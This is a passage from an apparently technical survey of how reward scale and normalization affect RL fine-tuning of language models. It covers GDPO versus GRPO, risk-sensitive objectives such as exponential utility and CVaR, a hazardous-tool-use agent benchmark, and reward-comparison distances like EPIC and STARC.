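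| Qwen3, 4 billion | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO beat GRPO on both goals in every row, but its accuracy was still below the untrained model's. The smallest model also did better with GDPO on all four easier tests. For the two larger models, accuracy differed by less than a point in most comparisons, with GDPO sometimes ahead and GRPO sometimes ahead.

In the coding experiment, test pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher with GDPO than with GRPO when the rewards were for passing tests and for response length. When the researchers added a reward for code without errors, pass rates were about equal, but GDPO led to fewer overlong responses and fewer bugs on all four benchmarks.

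### The real weight is w/σ

Dividing a reward by σ and multiplying it by w gives each point of the original reward a weight of w/σ. GDPO computes σ separately for each prompt, so the trade-off between goals differs by prompt even when the developer fixes w.

Suppose a developer divides each reward by its standard deviation across the sampled answers to a question, then gives helpfulness and safety equal weight. On a question about soup, the standard deviation is 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.02 for safety, so a point of safety counts 25 times as much as a point of helpfulness. On a question about drug doses, both standard deviations are 0.5, so the two count equally. Normalizing therefore gives safety the most weight on questions where the answers hardly differ in safety. Equalizing variances is no better a way to measure importance here than it was for adding up people's utilities.

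The weights also change during training, because dividing a 0/1 reward by σ gives more weight to improvements when the success rate is very low or very high. Bay and Yearick calculate a weight of about 4.6 at 5% or 95%, compared with 2 at 50%. GDPO normalizes each reward separately, so raising format compliance from 95% to 96% counts as much as raising accuracy from 50% to about 52.4%, and the weight on format keeps rising as the model approaches perfect compliance.

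As with a single reward, normalization magnifies the noise in a graded reward that hardly varies. When rewards are added, that noise also interferes with the learning signal from the other rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that when rewards are divided by their standard deviation, the lower bound on the noise in a prompt's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the reward variance, other things being equal.

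An exactly constant reward does no harm, because every response's deviation from the mean is 0. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) describes the small constant ε in the divisor as a safeguard for nearly constant rewards. But ε helps only when the spread is about as small as ε itself. With ε at 0.0001 and a spread of 0.001, the normalized noise is still 91% of the size it would be without ε.

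### When one goal is much easier

In the mathematics runs, both GRPO and GDPO reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, and accuracy fell at first. Liu, Dong and colleagues tried to give accuracy priority on the 7-billion-parameter model by lowering the weight of the length reward. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong responses, which clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25.

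The spread of the length reward explains part of this for GDPO. In a group of 16 responses, half might be correct and only one, a correct answer, too long. That answer gets normalized rewards of +1 for correctness and −3.87 for length, so the update encourages it only if the length weight is below 0.26. But GRPO was just as insensitive to the weights, even though it would give the same answer a positive advantage at any length weight below 0.53, so the difference in difficulty must also matter in other ways.

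The researchers' solution was to give the length reward only when the answer was also correct. More generally, an easy reward counts only if a harder one reaches a threshold. On AIME, this change raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO's accuracy rose less, from 50.2% to 53.3%, and 29.2% of its responses were too long. With the change, lowering the length weight steadily loosened the length limit, as intended.

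A conditional reward makes the ranking of responses robust to scale. A short correct answer gets the most, a long correct answer gets less, and a wrong answer gets the least, whatever positive weights the developer chooses and whether the code normalizes the rewards before or after adding them. With separate rewards, a short wrong answer can outrank a long correct one if the length weight is large enough. But if the harder reward is graded instead of 0 or 1, the condition depends on a threshold, and rescaling the reward without rescaling the threshold changes which responses qualify.

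Other projects use similar conditions. *DECOMPOSER* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to turn music files into readable programs. If a program fails to run, a penalty replaces both the faithfulness and the readability reward. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) rewards well-written image captions only if their length is close enough to that of a reference caption.

*LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with rewards for accuracy and generation speed. If every response in a group is wrong, only speed distinguishes them, so the model learns to produce wrong answers quickly. The method therefore discards prompts for which no sampled response is correct.

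### Confirmations and disputes

Several 2026 papers report gains from normalizing each reward before adding them. Hu, Jin and colleagues got fewer tied advantages and steadier training. Ye and colleagues got better image captions than with GRPO, using graded rewards instead of 0/1 rewards. Chen and colleagues measured an average accuracy gain of about 2% in answering questions about images.

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) give the clearest contrary evidence in *DVAO*. They trained two Qwen3 base models on mathematics with rewards for accuracy and length, both between 0 and 1. The table shows average accuracy on five tests, with the share of responses within the length limit in brackets.

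| Method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.8% (90.4%) | 33.3% (94.3%) |
| Add, then normalize | 39.0% (96.4%) | 46.3% (98.7%) |
| Normalize, then add | 38.8% (96.2%) | 45.4% (98.8%) |
| GDPO | 13.4% (97.8%) | 14.7% (100.0%) |
| DVAO | 42.2% (99.9%) | 47.5% (99.9%) |

The order of the two operations made almost no difference, but GDPO ended far below the untrained models. GDPO differs from the row above it only in batch normalization, which Liu, Dong and colleagues had found to prevent failures. One possible cause is that when most groups have no variation left, their advantages are zero, which shrinks the batch's standard deviation. If only a tenth of the groups still vary, dividing by this smaller standard deviation makes those groups' advantages about three times as large. The two teams started from different models, and neither team's experiments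 test this explanation.

DVAO, their own method, multiplies each weight by σ again. Since σ times the normalized reward is just r − μ, its advantage simplifies to

Σ wₖ(rₖ − μₖ) / Σ wₖσₖ

The numerator is the same as in GRPO, so the relative scale of the rewards matters again. Only the divisor differs, and it makes the update smaller on prompts where the rewards conflict.

Jiang and colleagues justify this by treating a small spread as a sign of noise. Ichihara and colleagues simulated the opposite situation, in which all three rewards rose with the quality of an action but random noise with a standard deviation of 10 swamped one of them. Dividing by the spread helped in that simulation. A developer can't tell which situation applies from the size of the spread alone.

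*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also keeps GRPO's numerator, but divides it by the square root of the sum of all correlations between the rewards, counting each varying reward's correlation with itself as 1. On four coding benchmarks with seven weighted rewards, the average scores of GRPO and GDPO were within 0.2 percentage points of each other for models of up to 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion, GRPO averaged 47.3%, GDPO 48.9% and CorrGRPO 51.5%. CorrGRPO also scored higher than both at every smaller size. However, its divisor doesn't change when all the rewards are scaled together, so doubling them doubles the advantages and, if there is a separate KL penalty, halves the effective KL coefficient.

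Other follow-ups still normalize each reward separately but change the later steps. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, multiply each reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is that reward's batch average, rescaled so that its minimum is 0 and its maximum is 1. With γ = 1, a format reward with s = 0.95 keeps 5% of its weight, which more than offsets the increase from dividing by its small spread. The method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons, with one training run per configuration. The researchers warn that a reward may be far below its nominal maximum and still have no room to improve.

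*GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses how rewards cancel when a response does well on one and badly on another. It removes such responses from the update and reports better results than GDPO on tool calling and on balancing helpfulness with safety. But the strictest version of its filter removes every response with above-average helpfulness and below-average safety, and a developer may particularly want to discourage those responses.

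*GPDPO* (2026) recovers some of the discarded information from pairs of responses that the rewards rank the same way. The better response in each pair doesn't depend on any reward's scale. In one run, GPDPO's average correctness reward late in training was 1.63, compared with 1.42 for GRPO and 1.40 for GD²PO, so GD²PO's filter alone gave no benefit in that run. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues against normalizing and adding rewards at all, because doing so still weights them implicitly.

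### The setting in training libraries

Liu, Dong and colleagues released GDPO implementations for three widely used training libraries, TRL, verl and NeMo-RL. In TRL, developers use one setting to choose whether rewards are normalized before or after they are summed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows it as `multi_objective_aggregation="normalize_then_sum"`, alongside a list of `reward_weights`. Fixed divisors also solved the problem of very different reward scales in the translation experiment, so the guide overstates the case when it calls GDPO essential for such rewards.

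The same weights have different effects under the two orders. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, equal weights in the add-first version correspond to weights of 1 and 5 in the normalize-first version. A developer who switches from add-first to normalize-first without changing the weights makes the reward with the smaller standard deviation count five times as much relative to the other.

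## Risk-sensitive objectives: which depend on scale and which do not

Every objective so far scores a policy by its average return, so a policy that always earns 5 scores the same as one that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability. A developer may prefer the steady policy if a return of 0 means a deleted database, or the erratic one if only the best of many attempts counts. Risk-sensitive objectives account for such preferences by replacing the average with another summary of the possible returns.

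One family of summaries starts from a utility function u, which gives the value of each return R to the decision maker. The certainty equivalent (CE) is the sure return that has the same utility as the gamble:

CE = u⁻¹(E[u(R)])

If u is the square root, the coin flip between 0 and 10 has an average utility of 1.58, so its certainty equivalent is 1.58² = 2.5. A certainty equivalent below the mean indicates risk aversion, and one above it risk seeking.

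### Exponential utility

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to maximize a certainty equivalent in a sequential task when the attitude to risk is constant. This means exponential utility, for which

CE(R; λ) = (1/λ)·log E[exp(λR)]

A negative λ makes the agent risk-averse and a positive λ makes it risk-seeking. As λ approaches 0, the formula approaches the mean. Replacing R by a·R + b gives

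CE(a·R + b; λ) = (1/λ)·log(exp(λb)·E[exp(aλR)]) = b + a·CE(R; aλ)

Adding a constant b to the reward adds b to every policy's score, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Training on a·R with risk parameter λ gives the same ranking as training on R with risk parameter aλ, so the scale a does affect it.

Suppose λ = −0.1 and the agent must choose between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10. The gamble is worth −10·log((1 + e⁻¹)/2) = 3.80, so the agent takes the sure 4. If we divide all rewards by 10, the gamble is worth 0.488 and the sure option 0.4, so the agent gambles. The agent prefers the gamble whenever the original rewards are multiplied by a positive number below about 0.82.

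For λ near 0, the certainty equivalent is approximately the mean plus (λ/2) times the variance. *Deep Hedging* (2022), a paper on training agents to offset financial risks, notes that this formula is exact for normally distributed returns. Multiplying rewards by a multiplies the mean by a but the variance by a², so small rewards make the agent nearly indifferent to risk.

Discounting also changes the scale of rewards, and it can make an agent contradict its own plan. A reward t steps away enters the return multiplied by γᵗ, so the agent's risk parameter for it is λγᵗ. At γ = 0.95, the multiplier falls below 0.82 after four steps. The agent in the example would therefore plan to gamble on a choice four steps away, but would pick the sure 4 if it recalculated on arrival. This conflict does not arise without discounting. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) studies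 a version that applies the certainty equivalent afresh at each step, which keeps λ from shrinking with delay. In that version, multiplying all rewards by a still has the same effect as multiplying λ by a.

### Six measures on one choice

The table applies six measures to the same choice. Each cell gives the value of the sure option first and the gamble second.

| Measure | Original rewards | Divided by 10 | 10 added |
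|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential utility, λ = −0.1 | 4 and 3.80 | 0.4 and 0.488 | 14 and 13.80 |
| Mean − 0.05·variance | 4 and 3.75 | 0.4 and 0.488 | 14 and 13.75 |
| Mean − 0.5·standard deviation | 4 and 2.50 | 0.4 and 0.25 | 14 and 12.50 |
| Mean of the worst 80% of outcomes | 4 and 3.75 | 0.4 and 0.375 | 14 and 13.75 |
| Square-root utility | 4 and 2.50 | 0.4 and 0.25 | 14 and 14.57 |
| Probability of at least 0.5 | 100% and 50% | 0% and 50% | 100% and 100% |

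**Mean minus variance.** With a penalty of k per unit of variance, a·R + b scores

a·E[R] + b − k·a²·Var(R) = a·(E[R] − a·k·Var(R)) + b

so scaling replaces k with a·k, as it did when Coste and colleagues penalized the variance across an ensemble of reward models. At large scales the results become absurd. With k = 0.05, a coin flip between 0 and 50 scores 25 − 31.25 = −6.25, so the agent would rather have a sure 0, although the flip never pays less.

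**Mean minus standard deviation** gives the same ranking at every scale. The standard deviation of a·R + b is a times that of R, so the score becomes a·(E[R] − k·SD(R)) + b. This measure can also score a free lottery ticket below having no ticket, whatever the scale. With k = 0.5, a ticket with a 10% chance of paying 10 and otherwise nothing scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while no ticket scores 0.

A related measure, the Sharpe ratio, divides the average return above a benchmark by the standard deviation of the return. *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) develops methods for maximizing it in sequential tasks. If the benchmark is 0, the reward's scale cancels from the ratio. Adding a constant to every return still changes the numerator but not the denominator, so it can change how policies rank.

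**Conditional value at risk (CVaR).** CVaR at level α is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. One can also write it as

CVaR(R) = max over η of η − (1/α)·E[max(η − R, 0)]

where the best η is the cutoff for the worst outcomes. If R becomes a·R + b, moving the cutoff to a·η + b turns the whole expression into a times its old value plus b. So neither scale nor shift affects the ranking.

**Power and logarithmic utility.** For positive returns and u(R) = Rᵖ, the average utility of a·R is aᵖ·E[Rᵖ], so the certainty equivalent is a times as large. With a logarithm, the scale only adds log a to every policy's utility. A shift does matter, because the value of a gain under these utilities depends on its size relative to the total. Adding 10 to each outcome turns the gamble into one between 10 and 20, which is a smaller relative risk. Under logarithmic utility, the original gamble has a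 certainty equivalent of 0 because it could return 0, but the shifted one has a certainty equivalent of 14.14, more than the sure 14.

**Probability of passing a threshold.** R ≥ T has the same probability as a·R + b ≥ a·T + b, so the ranking stays the same only if the threshold moves with the reward. If the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.05 when the rewards shrink tenfold, the probabilities are again 100% and 50%. A threshold on a second reward, such as a minimum for safety, must also move with that reward.

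*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) lists this objective as one use of exponential utility. For any negative λ, the probability that R is at or below the threshold T is at most exp(λ·(CE(R; λ) − T)). Multiplying the reward and threshold by the same positive constant changes which λ gives the tightest bound, but not the value of that bound, so a planner that searches over all negative λ gets the same result in any units.

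### Should risk grow with scale?

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have. Stated for rewards, they are:

- An option that never pays less than another must not score lower.
- Adding b to every outcome adds b to the score.
- Multiplying every outcome by a positive a multiplies the score by a.
- Two gambles held together score at least as much as the sum of their separate scores.

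CVaR satisfies all four. Exponential utility fails the third, and mean minus standard deviation fails the first.

*Deep Hedging* calls the third property somewhat unnatural, because the risk of a position should grow faster than its size. A loss of 10 million can bankrupt a firm that would survive ten losses of 1 million in different years. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) notes that the exponential alternative is finite only if extreme losses are sufficiently rare. Under the paper's price models, a trader who has sold a call option and sometimes holds less than one share against it has an exponential utility of minus infinity. CVaR is finite whenever the average loss is finite.

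The bankruptcy argument applies only when rewards have a real unit, such as money. The unit of a learned reward depends on how consistently the labellers agreed. In the earlier example, exponential utility would therefore make an agent trained on the careful group's labels four times as risk-averse as one trained on the hurried group's.

### The KL penalty as a certainty equivalent

The derivation of the optimal policy under a KL penalty also gave the highest achievable score, β·log Z. Since Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy,

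max over π of E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log E_ref[exp(r/β)]

The right side is the exponential certainty equivalent of the reference policy's reward with λ = 1/β, which is risk-seeking because λ is positive. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) reports that researchers in several fields found this identity independently. One can also use it to estimate the best achievable score by sampling from the reference policy alone, as *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) does.

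In the 0.9/0.1 example with β = 1, the reference policy's mean reward is 0.1 and the certainty equivalent is log(0.9 + 0.1·e) = 0.159. Multiplying the rewards by 10 raises the certainty equivalent to 7.70, or 0.770 in the original units. As the scale grows, the certainty equivalent in the original units moves from the reference policy's mean reward toward the reward of its best response.

However, the trained policy doesn't necessarily favour responses with uncertain rewards. A wide spread of rewards across the reference policy's responses is useful because training can make the high-reward responses more likely. If the reward for a single response is itself random, the objective uses its average, so a response that is equally likely to earn 0 or 10 counts as 5. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a different objective that applies the exponential formula to this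 uncertainty too. With β = 10, the same response would count as 6.20, so the policy would favour uncertain rewards over certain ones with the same average.

Reversing the signs in the identity gives a similar formula for risk aversion. If p is the distribution of outcomes,

CE(R; −1/β) = min over q of E_q[R] + β·KL(q‖p)

It is as if an opponent could change the odds from p to q, with a penalty of β per nat. For the gamble with λ = −0.1, the penalty is 10 per nat, and the opponent lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 27%. The average return falls to 2.69 and the penalty adds 1.11, for a total of 3.80. If we divide the rewards by 10, the same change in odds lowers the return by only a tenth as much but carries the same penalty, so the opponent lowers the chance only to 47.5%.

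### CVaR with a KL penalty

CVaR loses its independence of scale once training adds a KL penalty. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, and Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, subtract the penalty from each response's reward and then take the CVaR. With ℓ = log(π/π_ref), multiplying the reward by a gives

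CVaR(a·r − β·ℓ) = a·CVaR(r − (β/a)·ℓ)

so the effective KL coefficient is β/a, just as without CVaR.

If each response has a fixed score and the policy is unrestricted, the risk level α doesn't affect the optimal policy for a prompt. Under the ordinary optimal policy π*, r − β·ℓ equals β·log Z for every response, so the mean over the worst responses equals the overall mean. Every other policy does worse, because its mean over the worst responses is at most its overall mean, which is below β·log Z.

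In practice α does matter, presumably because real networks don't reach this optimum and α changes which samples they learn from most. On a safety task with a 70-million-parameter model, Liu and colleagues measured the average safety score of the worst 20% of responses. The score was −2.83 before training. Training with Chaudhary and colleagues' method raised it to 5.57 with α = 0.9 and 8.48 with α = 0.1. A single model that takes α as an input reached 8.54.

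Chaudhary and colleagues use Ziegler and colleagues' controller for β, which gradually offsets a change in reward scale. The algorithm for the single model uses a fixed β, so it does not offset such a change.

Another option is to take the CVaR of the reward alone and subtract β·KL afterwards. The optimal policy can then change abruptly with the reward's scale. In the 0.9/0.1 example with α = 0.5 and β = 1, the CVaR is 0 until the better response has a probability above 50%, at which point the KL is already 0.51 nats. If the reward's multiplier is below log 9 ≈ 2.20, the optimal policy gives the better response the same 10% probability as the reference policy. Just above that value, the probability jumps to 90%.

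### Keeping an agent's caution constant

Risk aversion changes the optimum more directly when the same action can turn out well or badly. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of this kind, SafeTask, in which an agent uses software tools to carry out ordinary business requests. In about 12% of episodes, a hidden hazard makes carrying out the request directly likely to cause irreversible harm. The agent can check first, but each check slightly reduces its reward.

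The method trains the agent with exponential utility at λ = −2. In the policy update, an episode with reward r is weighted in proportion to exp(λr), so the worst episodes count most. If a group's rewards have standard deviation σ and two episodes are z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from the mean, the logarithms of their weights differ by λσ·(z₁ − z₂). The agent's episodes become more alike during training, so σ shrinks and the risk aversion weakens. To prevent this, the method standardizes each group's rewards before applying the exponential, which is equivalent to using λ/σ on the original rewards.

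The table shows the percentage of hazardous episodes that ended in harm.

| Training | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | OLMo-3, 7 billion | Gemma-3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6 | 84.8 | 78.9 |
| GRPO | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| GRPO, negative rewards multiplied by 8 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.9 |
| Exponential utility on raw rewards | 71.9 | 90.8 | 99.6 |
| Exponential utility on standardized rewards (TAP) | 66.5 | 81.6 | 56.9 |

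TAP caused the least harm on all three models, though its harm rates were still high. When there was no hazard, its agents completed 94.1% to 99.0% of tasks, compared with 98.9% to 99.7% for GRPO.

Larger penalties helped little because GRPO's normalization mostly cancels them. Suppose that in a group of eight episodes, five act directly and earn 1, two check first and earn 0.9, and one acts directly and causes an accident worth −10. The two episodes that check first get an advantage of 0.36 each. If the accident were worth −1,000, they would get 0.38. In a group with no accident, where six episodes act directly and two check first, those two get −1.73 each, because the rewards then differ only by the 0.1 lost to checking.

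Dong and colleagues attribute GRPO's failure to its use of the mean. Their ablation doesn't fully establish this, because it doesn't test a larger penalty without the division by σ. With raw rewards, a large enough penalty would make checking better on average too.

Standardizing also changes the meaning of λ, which Dong and colleagues present as the user's attitude to risk. A single exponential utility function would make the agent more cautious when the stakes are higher. With λ/σ, the agent is equally cautious about a spread of 0.1 point and a spread of 10 points. For normally distributed rewards and λ = −2, the certainty equivalent is the mean minus one standard deviation at every reward scale.

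### Training for the best attempt

A positive λ suits tasks in which one excellent answer is worth more than many good ones. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a positive λ to train models on mathematics in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They used no KL penalty and didn't divide by the standard deviation, so only the choice of 0 and 1 as rewards set the scale.

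For a prompt with success rate p, the certainty equivalent is (1/λ)·log(1 − p + p·e^λ). Its slope at p = 0 is e^λ times its slope at p = 1, so at λ = 2 the hardest prompts get about 7.4 times as much weight as the easiest. If a correct answer earned 4 points instead of 1, with λ still at 2, the factor would be e⁸, or nearly 3,000. *CurveRL* (2026) proves that as λ grows, the update direction approaches that of maximizing the average of log p.

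At λ = 2, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 28.6% of test problems on a single attempt, compared with 26.6% under GRPO. Given 32 attempts per problem, it solved 48.3% at least once, compared with 45.3%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved by 4.5 points with 32 attempts but did not improve on a single attempt. The researchers also tried changing λ during training, but no schedule gave higher single-attempt accuracy than keeping λ at 2.

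A fixed λ is harder to choose when rewards come in different units. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one research problem at a time, looking for a single record-breaking solution. In a programming contest, the model's best solution scored 567,062 and the best human solution scored 566,997. With λ = 2, the model's solution would get e¹³⁰ times the weight of the human one. When they optimized code for speed, the reward was 1 divided by the runtime. With the same λ, if the runtime is in microseconds, cutting it from 1,371 to 1,161 would increase a solution's weight by only about 0.03%.

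They therefore choose λ separately for each group of solutions, so that the KL divergence of the weights from equal weights is log 2, the same as if half of the solutions shared all the weight equally. Multiplying the rewards by a divides λ by a, and adding a constant leaves λ unchanged, so the weights stay the same in both cases. The method also has a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.1 on most problems, but it subtracts the penalty from advantages computed with these weights, so the effective KL coefficient doesn't depend on the reward's units either.

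*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) uses the same rule but caps λ for cases where more than half of the solutions tie for the best reward. No value of λ reaches the target in these cases, since even giving the tied solutions all the weight produces a divergence below log 2. The weights then depend on the cap times the gaps between rewards, so the reward scale can matter again if those gaps are tiny.

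## Comparing reward functions with measures that ignore scale

Developers usually check a learned reward by training a policy on it and looking at what the policy does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) calls this the rollout method. Training takes a lot of compute, and when the policy behaves badly, the training algorithm may be at fault rather than the reward. A policy can also behave well even though the reward is wrong. Suppose a user likes state A best, then B, then C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The trained agent correctly goes to A. The mistake shows only if A later becomes unreachable, because the agent then goes to C instead of B.

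Subtracting one reward from the other takes less computation but is misleading. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a reward and a large multiple of it are far apart numerically but rank all policies the same way. The rewards 0.001·r and −0.001·r are almost equal but rank policies in opposite orders. Several groups have therefore designed distances that first remove differences that don't affect the ranking, including scale.

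### EPIC

Gleave and his co-authors introduced the first such distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It starts by rewriting each reward in a canonical form that contains no potential shaping:

C(s,u,s′) = R(s,u,s′) + E[γR(s′,U,S′) − R(s,U,S′) − γR(S,U,S′)]

R(s,u,s′) is the reward for taking action u in state s and arriving in s′. The capital letters S, S′ and U stand for independent random states and actions. If someone has shaped the reward with a potential Φ whose average over states is m, the four terms change as follows:

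| Term | Change due to shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s,u,s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γR(s′,U,S′) | γ²m − γΦ(s′) |
| −R(s,U,S′) | −γm + Φ(s) |
| −γR(S,U,S′) | −γ²m + γm |

The changes add up to 0, so shaped and unshaped versions of a reward have the same canonical form.

The next step computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, the coverage distribution. The distance is

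D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The Pearson distance between two rewards is 0 when they are perfectly correlated, 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly negatively correlated. Correlation ignores positive scaling and shifts, so r and a·r + b are at distance 0 for any a > 0.

Shaping does not apply to the responses to a single prompt, so the distance between two rewards depends only on their correlation. If one reward gives three responses 0, 1 and 2, a reward that gives them 0, 5 and 10 is at distance 0 from the first. A reward that gives them 0, 1 and 10 ranks them in the same order but is at distance 0.21, and a reward that gives them 0, 2 and 1 is at distance 0.5.

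Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on regret, the return that an agent loses under one reward by following a policy that is optimal for the other:

regret ≤ 16·K·‖R‖·D/(1 − γ)

‖R‖ measures the overall size of the reward used to compute the regret. K is large if either optimal policy often makes transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. The limit also applies to untested environments if K accounts for the transitions made there.

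This limit on regret is very loose. With 32 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, the general guarantee is only that K is at most 4,096. At γ = 0.95, the factor multiplying ‖R‖·D is then about 1.3 million. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, regret can't exceed 40 anyway, so for ‖R‖ = 1 the limit is informative only when D is below about 0.00003. The theorem still proves that regret goes to 0 as D does.

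### STARC

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances with a stronger guarantee. Its canonical form removes potential shaping and also any change that keeps each action's expected reward the same. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Adding 10 to the reward for reaching one and subtracting 10 for reaching the other doesn't change the average, so no policy gains or loses. One canonical form that removes both kinds of change is

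c(s,u) = E[R(s,u,S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

where S′ is now the state that actually follows u, and V gives the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as a uniformly random one. The result is the advantage of action u under that policy.

STARC then removes the scale by dividing each canonical reward by a norm, such as the square root of the sum of its squared values. It compares the two scaled rewards using any ordinary distance measure. If both steps use the square-root norm, the distance ranges from 0 to 2.

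Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. It is also sound, meaning that for some constant U, whenever the second reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U·(max J₁ − min J₁)·d

where J₁ is the expected return under the first reward and d is the distance. The distance is complete as well, because some pair of policies always loses at least another constant times the same range times d. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a low worst-case regret. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

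They also prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment. In one example, an agent can go left or right, and either action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. Both rewards give 100 for reaching X and −100 for reaching Y. The first adds 1 for going left, and the second adds 1 for going right. The agent can't influence whether it reaches X or Y, so the best policy under the second reward is the worst under the first. Yet the EPIC distance is only 0.005, because the shared ±100 terms dominate the correlation, and replacing 100 with 10,000 would shrink it to 0.00005. STARC averages these terms out and gives the maximum distance of 2.

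This doesn't contradict EPIC's theorem, because the ‖R‖ in its bound grows with the 100 points. Skalse, Motwani and their co-authors argue that regret should be compared with the range of returns that policies can achieve. Here, that range comes only from the extra point.

EPIC's inclusion of luck helps if the environment may change. If going left later leads reliably to Y, the 100 points matter more than the extra 1, and those 100 points are the same in both rewards. Skalse and colleagues proved in an earlier paper that two rewards can give every action the same expected reward in one environment, while in another the second can give any expected rewards at all to the actions whose outcomes differ between the two environments. A STARC distance is therefore informative only for the environment used to compute it.

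The researchers compared 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the STARC version with the same norm. A different norm raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. The choice of norm mattered more for EPIC's canonical form, whose correlation fell to 0.052 with one combination.

Estimating the distance from samples is harder. On a simulated robot arm, the distance between a reward and its shaped version should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90. For the negated reward, the estimate was 1.71 instead of 2. The order of the five test rewards was still correct, so such estimates are better for ranking rewards than for judging one on its own.

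### Impossible and missing transitions

EPIC's canonical form averages over random pairs of states, including pairs that no action connects. A network that has learned a reward from a household robot's experience has never seen the robot jump across the room, so its score for that transition is arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). It keeps the correlation but uses the canonical form

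R(s,u,s′) + E[γR(s′,U,S″) − R(s,U,S′) − γR(S′,U,S″)]

where a model of the environment supplies S′ as a state that can follow s, and S″ as one that can follow s′. Only the last term can still include impossible transitions, and those at least connect nearby states.

On a robot-arm task, the true reward led to an average return of 82.4. The researchers compared it with two learned rewards:

| Learned reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Return of the trained policy |
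|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to numerical scores | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC ranks the worse reward as closer, while DARD ranks the two correctly. DARD does poorly when neighbouring transitions all have almost the same reward, as with a robot that moves in tiny steps, because noise then dominates the small differences. Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a limit on regret. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues add that DARD can assign a positive distance to two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions.

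Sometimes the developer has only a sample of transitions and can't query the reward elsewhere. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, designed the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) for this case. Its canonical form is

R(s,u,s′) + E[γR(s′,U,S₁) − R(s,U,S₂) − γR(S₃,U,S₄)
+ γ²R(S₁,U,S₅) − γR(S₂,U,S₆) + γR(S₃,U,S₆) − γ²R(S₄,U,S₅)]

S₁ and S₂ are the states that follow s′ and s, respectively. S₃ covers all starting states in the sample, and S₄ the states that follow them. S₅ and S₆ are the states that follow S₁ and S₂, respectively. The first line resembles EPIC, but the potentials no longer cancel because it uses states that occur together. The terms in the second line cancel the remaining potentials.

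When transitions are missing, all of these methods leave some shaping in the reward. If M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward, the remaining shaping relative to the size of the reward is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. The proof assumes that almost all missing transitions are ones that don't follow the environment's dynamics.

Nyanhongo and colleagues tested the distances by using them to find a reward function's nearest neighbours among labelled examples, and so identify which agent had produced it. SRRD was the most accurate in 23 of 28 combinations of task and reward type. Its lead was often a few percentage points, but for one reward type in a drone-combat task its accuracy was 78.3%, against 65.1% for DARD and 63.7% for EPIC. SRRD also ends with a correlation, so it ignores scale like the others.

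### What a distance of 0 leaves out

The right distance measure depends on what the developer will compute from the reward. Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward leave various results the same in a fixed environment.

| Result that must stay the same | Changes allowed |
|---|---|
| The set of optimal policies | Any that keep the same actions optimal in every state |
| The ranking of all policies by expected return | Potential shaping; changes that keep each action's expected reward; multiplication by a positive number |
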